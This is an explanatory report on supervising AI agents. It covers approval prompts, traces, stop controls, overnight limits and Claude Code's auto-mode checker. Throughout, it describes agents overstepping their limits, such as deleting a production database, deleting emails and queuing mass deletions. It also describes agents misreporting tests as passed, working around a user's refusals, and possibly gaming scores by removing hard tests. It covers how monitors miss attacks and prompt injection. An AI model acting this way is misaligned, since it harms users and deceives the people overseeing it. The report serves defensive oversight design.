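| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

The one failed pizza order included garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have caught the mistake by looking at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

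In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error, which occurred in six runs, was estimating the youth price when it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to after doing something else.

The second study tested three shorter displays of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the list. They also took longest with the list, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the other two. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the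 gap.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages in the full trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. But overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the new interface, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%, or 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35.

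The new interface also raised people's average confidence when they missed an error, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a scale from 1 to 7. People using the ordinary trace had been much surer when they rightly accepted an answer (5.05) than when they wrongly accepted one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface, where confidence in right acceptances was 4.71. A team that asks for a second opinion whenever a supervisor feels unsure would lose that warning sign of a missed error.

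These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap in accuracy. The interface could well explain their misplaced confidence. It put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its trace, even if the trace was wrong, so people saw the agent's own account again in a more convincing form.

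### Four approval prompts compared

Hossain and colleagues tested what people need to see before an action runs. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The last presented the same facts as the full log, arranged around a statement of the combined consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the restriction.

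| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but this is less certain. Participants approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the statement. However, only 20 people used each interface, and each saw six harmful requests, so the 120 decisions were not independent. A few unusually trusting people in one group could account for much of the gap.

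The researchers estimated the reduction at 7.9 percentage points, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between scenarios. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a small harm. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

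The statement did not help when the violation depended on how several steps were connected. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. The study may also overstate how well all four interfaces work, since people catch fewer dangers when dangers are rare.

### What to put in an approval prompt

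These findings support a prompt that answers the questions a supervisor would otherwise have to investigate. For the invoice example, it might look like this:

| What to show | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Original restriction | Send the auditor "summary totals only" |
| Exact action | Email report.csv to the approved auditor |
| Effect | The auditor receives individual invoice rows |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take the file back once it is sent |
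| Independent evidence | The file itself, and the recorded step that copied the rows into it |

The supervisor should see the restriction in the user's own words, because a paraphrase could omit the word "only". The program that will carry out the action should supply its exact details and require new approval if they change after approval.

The effect is harder to show because someone or something has to find out what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project. It records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, then keeps the changes or rolls them back. The researchers tested it with an AI model as the approver, on pairs of tasks in which the request and command were identical but only one of the tools was harmful. The model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands without the recorded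 effects and 1.0% with them. With the recorded effects, it still stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm but did not have the same benefit, because the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. Human approvers might get different results, but they also cannot tell two identical commands apart without more information. Trial runs suit staging well, since the team already works in a copy. Caper blocks network access during the trial run because it cannot undo a message once it is sent. A trial run can also mislead if a tool behaves differently the next time.

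The evidence for showing supervisors whether an action can be undone comes from incidents, since neither Hossain's study nor Grunde-McLaughlin's tested it. Of the file-damage reports that mentioned recovery, 40% described files the user could not fully restore. At PocketOS, a useful prompt would have shown that the volume held the production database and its backups, and that deletion was immediate. Developers seem to want this protection too. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

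A team can make most file changes reversible and let the supervisor review them together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of modified, deleted and renamed files instead of a series of commands. Reading a password cannot be undone this way, so the system asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

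### A trace that people can check

The program around the model can record each tool call and its result as it happens, without relying on the agent to describe them. The trace should link the agent's claims to this record. For example, a claim that the tests passed should link to the test run and the version of the code it tested, or be flagged if no such run exists. The version matters because in the "deployed and healthy" case, the evidence was genuine but came from older code.

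A program can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The detector's underlying model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. The supervisor should still be able to open the evidence, because a confident but wrong summary could mislead them, just as the green check marks may have.

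Most people will not read the whole trace. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. The top of the trace should therefore list the agent's assumptions and anything it could not find, with links to the details. In the aquarium task, "youth price not found, estimated" would have been more useful than another page of screenshots.

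The supervisor should also be able to see which actions a person approved and which a program let through. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action automatically, in one case creating an email draft, without telling the user, even though the setting was "Needs approval". A supervisor who relied on that setting would have assumed that no such action could happen without their approval.

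The supervisor also needs missing evidence to be labeled. In a separate test, the monitor behind Hossain's consequence statements missed 7 of 120 violations and reported that it could not decide on another 6. A supervisor can investigate the undecided cases, but a missed violation looks the same as a safe action.

### The cost in time and effort

Better prompts take longer to read. In Hossain's study, the median decision took about twice as long with the consequence statement as with the conventional prompt, and participants rated their workload at 43 out of 100 instead of 27. They also refused more legitimate requests, which can create more work for the agent and the developer. Caper's trial runs take little time by comparison, about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

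Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and Hossain's approval rates and decision times hold. Over 3,000 prompts, the consequence statement would stop about one more dangerous action than the conventional prompt, though the real benefit would probably be smaller with dangers this rare. The supervisor would also spend about 14 more hours on decisions and refuse about 175 more harmless actions. The added time and refusals would be reasonable for saving a company's database but far too much for preventing a badly named file, so a team should reserve its most detailed prompts for actions that could do serious harm.

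## Stopping a fast agent, and supervising one that runs unattended

Unlike someone answering an approval prompt, a supervisor who watches live has to read, judge and react while the agent keeps working.

### The time condition

Live watching prevents harm only if the supervisor finishes four steps in time. They have to notice the first sign of trouble, understand it, decide to step in, and make the stop take effect:

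$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}} < W$$

Here $W$ is the window, the time from the first visible sign to irreversible harm.

Suppose an agent writes that it will remove an unused disk, and two seconds later asks the hosting company to delete it. The company takes one second to do so, so $W$ is three seconds. A supervisor who is already looking at the trace might need one second to notice the sentence, five to work out that the disk is in use, one to decide and one to press the stop key. The supervisor would then stop the agent after eight seconds, five seconds after the disk was deleted.

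PocketOS lost its database in about nine seconds. Even if the deletion had taken longer, stopping the agent after it sent the command would probably have changed nothing, because the hosting company was carrying out the deletion. A single irreversible request therefore needs a safeguard in place beforehand, such as an approval prompt, an automatic check or a credential that does not allow deletion. Delaying deletion, as Railway now does, also gives the team more time to intervene.

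Live watching works better against damage that builds up. An agent deleting two emails per second would take 50 minutes to empty an inbox of 6,000. A supervisor who glances at the screen regularly might take 40 seconds to notice, 12 to understand, 3 to decide and 5 to stop the agent. In that minute the agent would delete 120 emails, or 2% of the inbox. The supervisor could not have saved the first few, but would save the remaining 5,880. If the supervisor had spent ten minutes on other work first, the agent would have deleted 1,320 emails, or 22%.

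When damage builds up at a steady rate, the loss is roughly that rate multiplied by the total response time. The team can therefore reduce the loss by slowing the agent down as well as by reacting faster. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, the agent would delete 10 emails during the one-minute response instead of 120.

### How long people take to take over

The response times in these examples are illustrative, but researchers have measured similar responses in automated driving, where a person has to take control when the car meets something it cannot handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. People took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

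Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to respond if they were using a handheld device. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, although few studies tested this. A supervisor who does other work while the agent runs should probably have an audible alert too.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that a considerable share of drivers need much longer than average to take control. They propose that a car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. A team that times its own supervisors should likewise plan around the slow responses rather than the average.

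Reading an unfamiliar command may take much longer than taking over a car. The driving studies typically measure the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, and braking is often reasonable even before the driver fully understands the hazard. A driver can also recognise an obstacle at a glance, while a supervisor may have to look up which disk a string of letters and digits refers to. In Hossain's experiment, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide on the shortest approval prompt, about six times the average takeover time. If the agent had kept running while they decided, they might have been faster, but probably also less accurate.

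Like the driver, a supervisor can stop the agent first and read afterwards. This makes sense when a pause does little harm and the agent can resume where it left off. It would still not reliably save the disk in the first example, because the supervisor needs three seconds to notice, decide and press the key, and the window is exactly three seconds long. The supervisor would also have to stop the agent at every mention of a deletion, and most deletions are harmless.

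### What a stop control has to do

The stop messages Summer Yue typed went to the same model that was deleting her emails, and they had no effect. A stop control should act on the program that runs the agent, or on the machine it runs on, so that it works whatever the model does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) raises the related risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, will produce agents that evade oversight.

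The supervisor must also be able to reach the stop button from wherever they are, which Yue could not do. If they receive alerts on a phone, the button should be there too.

An agent can start child processes, separate programs that may keep running after the agent itself has ended, so closing its window may not stop them. For example, it might start a script that deletes old files in the background. The stop control has to end these processes and any subagents too.

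Some of the agent's work may run on other companies' services, where the team cannot end a process directly. The control should therefore also revoke the agent's credentials so that those services refuse new requests, though they may still complete requests they have already accepted. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check caught the commands before they ran. If another service had already accepted the deletions, someone would have had to cancel them there, even after stopping the agent.

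Stopping an agent abruptly can itself do damage. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it halfway may leave some records in both and others in neither. The stop control should record which actions had finished, which were under way and which had not started. Where possible, the agent should also group its changes into transactions, which a database applies either completely or not at all.

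A team can rehearse the stop with a harmless task. The agent starts a background script that uses its credentials to write the time to a staging database every second. The supervisor then receives an unexpected alert and has to stop the agent from wherever they are. The last entry in the database shows how long the whole response took. The team should then check separately that the script has ended and that the credentials no longer work, because either would be enough to stop the entries. Practice may also make people faster. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers were a second quicker the second time they had to take over.

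### How many agents one person can supervise

Everything so far assumes one supervisor per agent, but people often run several agents at once. Research on robots offers a simple estimate of how many a person can handle, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it working well again:

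$$\text{agents per person}=\frac{\text{neglect time}+\text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

If a coding agent works well for 10 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, each cycle lasts 14 minutes and occupies the supervisor for 4 of them. The formula gives 14/4, or 3.5 agents, which in practice means three.

This figure is optimistic. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction time grows as a person takes on more robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. The formula also works best for robots like the one in their main example, which drives in a given direction until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits for instructions. A coding agent also waits after asking a question, but it keeps going if it has misread its task. If it goes wrong one minute after the supervisor turns to the other two agents, it may run for another nine minutes before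 the supervisor looks again. At two deletions a second, it could delete 1,080 emails in that time.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, adapted the formula for drones by adding a waiting time. This includes the time a drone waits while the operator deals with another one, and the time a problem goes unnoticed:

$$\text{agents per person}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}+\text{waiting time}}+1$$

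If a coding agent's problems typically go unnoticed for four minutes and the supervisor takes another two to get to them, the result falls from 3.5 agents to 10/(4 + 6) + 1, or 2.

In a simulation with four drones, waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. The reduction was still 36% with a highly automated system that called for the operator only in exceptional cases. Cummings and Mitchell regard even the revised figure as an upper limit. They also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the coding example, three agents would keep the supervisor busy 86% of the time and two agents 57%, so two is the safer number.

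Neglect time can also shrink during a run. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' errors tend to cluster. A statistical model predicted an agent's later errors better when it included the agent's recent ones. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place even though an earlier search had found it. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already read the code containing that step. The analysis was exploratory, and the sessions used to test the coding-agent predictions contained only 52 errors. Still, the finding is a reason to stay with an agent that has just made a mistake instead of moving on to the next agent.

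### How long agents run and how often people interrupt

Most people still run one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that about two thirds of users outside the company never had two agents working at once during a week in June 2026. Inside OpenAI, 10.7% of users kept to one, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point. Under the simple fan-out formula, a person who needs four minutes per interaction can handle five agents only if each works acceptably for 16 minutes unattended.

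Most runs are also short. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Even a short turn can contain many actions. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, found an average of 11 tool calls per request.

The longest runs leave far more time for an unnoticed error to grow. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Baumann and colleagues put it at 55 minutes in their own data. Runs have probably become longer since then. Vorwerck (2026) reports in the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than it did when approval prompts were the default.

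People supervise differently as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, Anthropic found that about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

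This is plausible, but it does not show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Someone who approves each step has less reason to interrupt, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the common reasons do not include a separate category for preventing dangerous actions.

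The supervisor cannot count on the agent to stop and ask, either. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

### Leaving an agent to run overnight

Some people now run more agent work in a day than anyone could watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that Codex users at the 99th percentile within OpenAI ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. The tasks are also getting larger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that in May a quarter of individual users gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

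Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (proposed code changes) for someone to review. Nuro uses such runs for tasks with a measurable goal, and its engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. The example shows how a team can organise an overnight run, but Anthropic chose it to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such runs go wrong.

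Approval prompts are of little use at night, because the agent stops at the first one and waits until morning. Turning off all checks is dangerous, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against it outside isolated environments. The team therefore has to decide in advance what would make a supervisor step in, and have programs outside the agent enforce those limits. For a coding agent, the limits might be:

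| Limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seven hours | The agent's credentials expire |
| Spending | $100 for the model and cloud services | The providers refuse further requests |
| Scope | One branch of the code and one test database | Other systems reject the agent's credentials |
| Deletions | 20 files | The run pauses |

With such limits, the maximum loss no longer depends on how fast a person reacts. An agent limited to deleting 20 files can't delete more, even if the supervisor doesn't respond until morning. The limit has to block the action, because a spending alert that only sends an email lets the agent keep spending until someone reads it.

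The run should also pause automatically when something looks wrong, even if it is within its limits. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. At night nobody is there to approve actions, so the agent waits at the next prompt. A team can add its own triggers, such as several errors close together or a failed login, which can leave an agent stuck.

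The system should pause the agent before alerting anyone, because a person who is asleep may need twenty minutes to find a laptop and understand the problem. The alert should go to a named person, with a second person as backup, because everyone in a group may assume someone else is dealing with it. The person should be told which limit or trigger caused the pause and what the agent was doing, so they can decide whether the problem can wait until morning.

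The agent's work should be easy to undo. The agent can write code on a separate branch and change only a copy of the data, leaving release to a person. It should not contact anyone outside the team, since a sent message can't be undone. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he does not let the automatic check approve emails or chat messages to other people.

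An agent working all night can easily produce more changes than one person can review in the morning, so the team should limit the number of changes to what the reviewer has time for. If the agent was trying to improve a score, the reviewer should also check how it did so, because an agent can raise a score by removing the hardest test cases instead of improving the code.

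## Choosing which actions a person approves, a program checks or nobody may take

A supervisor can examine only a few actions a day carefully, so the team should decide before a run which actions are worth that attention and what should happen to the rest.

### Sorting actions into four groups

Each kind of action can run freely inside the sandbox (a sealed environment, such as an isolated staging copy), pass an automatic check, wait for a person, or stay impossible for the agent. A team can choose by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

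1. Could the action do damage that the team cannot repair, and can the agent do its job without it? If so, make it impossible.
2. Does the action affect only the sandbox, and can the team undo it? If so, let it run freely.
3. Does the decision need human judgement, or could one mistake cause serious harm that is hard to undo? If so, the action waits for a person.

Everything else goes to the automatic check. For a coding agent, the result might look like this:

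| Action | Can the team undo it? | Possible harm | Needs human judgement? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Yes, with version control | Broken code in staging | No | Runs freely |
| Run the tests on disposable data | Yes | A wasted test run | No | Runs freely |
| Install a package the project does not list | Partly | Malicious code runs in staging | Rarely | Automatic check |
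| Discard unsaved code changes | No | A few hours of lost work | Rarely | Automatic check |
| Upload code to the agent's own branch | Partly, as copies may remain | A password leaks with the code | Rarely | Automatic check |
| Release code to production | Usually, but users may be affected first | An outage | Yes | Person |
| Email a customer | No | A false or confidential message | Yes | Person |
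| Delete production backups | No | Permanent loss of data | The agent never needs to | Impossible |

Discarding unsaved changes suits an automatic check because a program can detect whether there are any. It is much harder for a program to judge whether to tell a customer about a fault today or after it is fixed.

The same action can belong in different groups in different environments. An agent can freely empty a staging database that a script rebuilds in a minute. But if the database holds the only copy of test records that took a week to prepare, a person should approve the command. The team can often reduce approvals by making actions reversible, here by copying the records.

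An instruction is not enough to prevent the actions that nobody may take. The agent must lack the credentials for these actions and must not be able to change its own permissions.

Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows* recommends involving people at decision points, such as merging code, deploying it and granting access to secrets, instead of at every step. But Microsoft also suggests requiring approval whenever an agent edits files or runs commands. In a sealed staging copy, this would take up much of the supervisor's attention with edits that version control can undo.

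A trial run will show whether the actions are sorted well. If the supervisor gets 50 prompts in a session, too many actions require a person's approval. By that point, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were blocking only about 5% of dangerous commands.

### Approving a plan or approving each command

Suppose an agent has to move customer records into a new table. It plans to copy the records, switch the program over and delete the old table. A supervisor who reads the plan first can ask the agent to keep the old table for a month. If they approve each command instead, the deletion may come up as the thirty-eighth of forty prompts, when it looks like the natural next step.

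A person can judge the agent's approach from its plan, but a person or program still has to check the commands. A plan to delete "the old table" does not show which database the command will reach, and the agent may depart from the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore the project but normally cannot edit it until the user approves the plan. The user can then choose to approve each edit or rely on the automatic check.

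The gap between the 39% of plans and the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code users reject suggests that they read plans more closely. But the number of steps in a plan could explain the whole gap. Imagine a user who dislikes 3% of all steps, whether they see them singly or in a plan, and rejects any plan with a step they dislike. If each plan has 16 steps and their objections are independent, the share they reject is

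$$1-(1-0.03)^{16}\approx 39\%$$

This user rejects 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully than single commands.

The button for rejecting a plan may also raise the figure. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so some rejections are requests for changes. People who ask for a plan may be more inclined to discuss it. Researchers would have to plant the same dangerous step in plans and in individual prompts to find out whether users notice more dangers in plans.

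Rejecting a plan has one clear advantage over refusing a command, because it rules out the whole approach and not just one way of carrying it out. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. The developer thought it had worked around the refusals. Telling an agent to "do nothing that requires my password" is therefore better than just refusing it access to the password file.

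### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026, and it has been the default starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The program around the model first applies any rules that the user or their company has written. An "allow" rule lets an action run, an "ask" rule prompts for approval and a "deny" rule blocks the action. If no rule applies, Claude can generally read files and edit the project without further checks. A separate AI model checks most other actions, including shell commands that change something and requests to outside services. By default, it blocks actions such as production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside services.

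The checking model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents the agent from talking the checking model into approving a bad action and stops hostile text in a web page or file from reaching the checking model directly. But it also leaves the checking model with less evidence. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the checking model may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

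The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons about the case before making a final decision. In Anthropic's tests of the version released in March, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but also let through a few dangerous actions that the first would have blocked.

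The checking model is supposed to judge whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would help with the task. For example, a user may say "cancel my job" without giving its number. If the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the check should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

When a check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user sees a notification and can manually approve a retry. In most sessions, the only reason Claude receives for the block is "Blocked by classifier". Michael and Roesner found a wider problem in commercial agents, which often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that offers little transparency or control.

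Auto mode returns control to the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and resumes once they approve an action. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. In a run without a user to ask, the blocked action does not happen but Claude keeps working, so a team that wants the run to stop at that point has to arrange this itself.

Codex has a comparable check. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when the check refuses an action, the agent must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround, but must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Repeated refusals interrupt the agent's turn. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this check than in manual mode.

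Users can keep some decisions for themselves in auto mode. For example, an "ask" rule for uploading code prompts the user each time. A user can also type "don't push", and the check will block uploads. But the checking model gets this instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction. A "deny" rule survives compaction because it is outside the conversation.

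### What the evidence says about auto mode

Anthropic tested the March version of the check on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checking model treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

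The check has since improved against deliberate attacks. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the checking model more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

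Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could lead an agent to do harm. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode's check, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

The evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap was similar at every level of severity tested.

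The flagging could also have created a gap between the modes. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, five of them seriously harmful, the safety systems might have flagged those five and 75 harmless sessions in manual mode, making 6.3% of the flagged sessions harmful (5 of 80). If they flagged the five and 203 harmless sessions in auto mode, the share would be 2.4% (5 of 208). Auto mode would look much safer even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot tell how much this matters. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

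However, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed many unauthorised actions in AmPermBench, a stress test of deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Clearer requests can help with such tasks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent may then propose deleting a colleague's files, and the automatic permission check has no stated limit to apply. The researchers added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. The automatic checks of three coding agents missed most actions that broke these limits when they were unstated, but at most about a quarter once the sentence was added. The checks also blocked legitimate work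 less often. When the agents repeated the tasks in 384 runs with the limits stated, they never proposed an action outside them.

The researchers took these limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, whereas a real user will forget some. Writing "only my files, only in staging" at the start is still worthwhile, especially in auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

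Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes production changes therefore still applies in auto mode. When it introduced the mode, Anthropic acknowledged that the change was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had carefully reviewed every action. It may well be an improvement for people who click through prompts or have turned them off.

### What a person adds to the automatic check

A team might hope to get the best of both by having a person approve every command as well. Anthropic's experiment allows an estimate, because the check and the 1,053 testers judged the same dangerous commands:

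| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. People caught another 6, so together they blocked 943, or 89.6%.

It would be a mistake to estimate this benefit by multiplying the two miss rates. The check missed 11.0% of the commands and people missed 86.4%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss

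$$0.110\times 0.864\approx 9.5\%$$

and together they would catch 90.5%. The correct calculation uses the share that people missed *among the commands the check had missed*:

$$\frac{116}{1{,}053}\times\frac{110}{116}=\frac{110}{1{,}053}\approx 10.4\%$$

People caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, even though the 5% rests on just six commands. Some commands probably looked less dangerous to both people and the checking model.

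The extra safety would also take a lot of work. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the catch rates stayed the same, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check had missed. A developer who knows the system might do much better than these testers, particularly when the decision depends on facts the check does not have access to, such as which disk is still in use. But this supports asking the developer about a few important actions more than it supports showing them every command.

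If a person could overrule every block by the program, and behaved as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both the testers and the program had blocked would be stopped. People would probably take more care after a warning, so this estimate is pessimistic. Still, a team should block the most harmful actions even when a person approves them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar result among people outside the software industry. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In one version, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The model referred all seven excessive actions,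 but participants approved them 46% of the time.

### Rules that people write in advance

In another version of the experiment, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in a group that reviewed each action individually. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

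Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The categories were part of the problem, because three of them contained both useful and excessive actions. A rule against spending money, for example, would also have blocked an airport ride the user had requested. But every action in the private-information category was excessive, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" there, while 10 chose "never". Participants did not know what the agent would try to read, so waiting to decide may have seemed reasonable.

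The study does not show why people with their own rules approved more. Perhaps they assumed that the rules had already dealt with the worst actions. No real money or messages were at stake, and developers might write more precise rules than the participants did. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover and offering narrower rules, such as one that lets the agent message a single recipient but requires it to ask before messaging anyone new.

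A rule that lets a coding agent run any Python program in effect lets it do almost anything, because the agent can write the program. Auto mode sets aside such broad rules, so these commands still go to the check, but it keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests.

Software practitioners say they decide on permissions using much the same criteria as the sorting procedure. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. About two thirds were less willing when a request did not fit the task. Sixty-two percent would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant full administrator rights.

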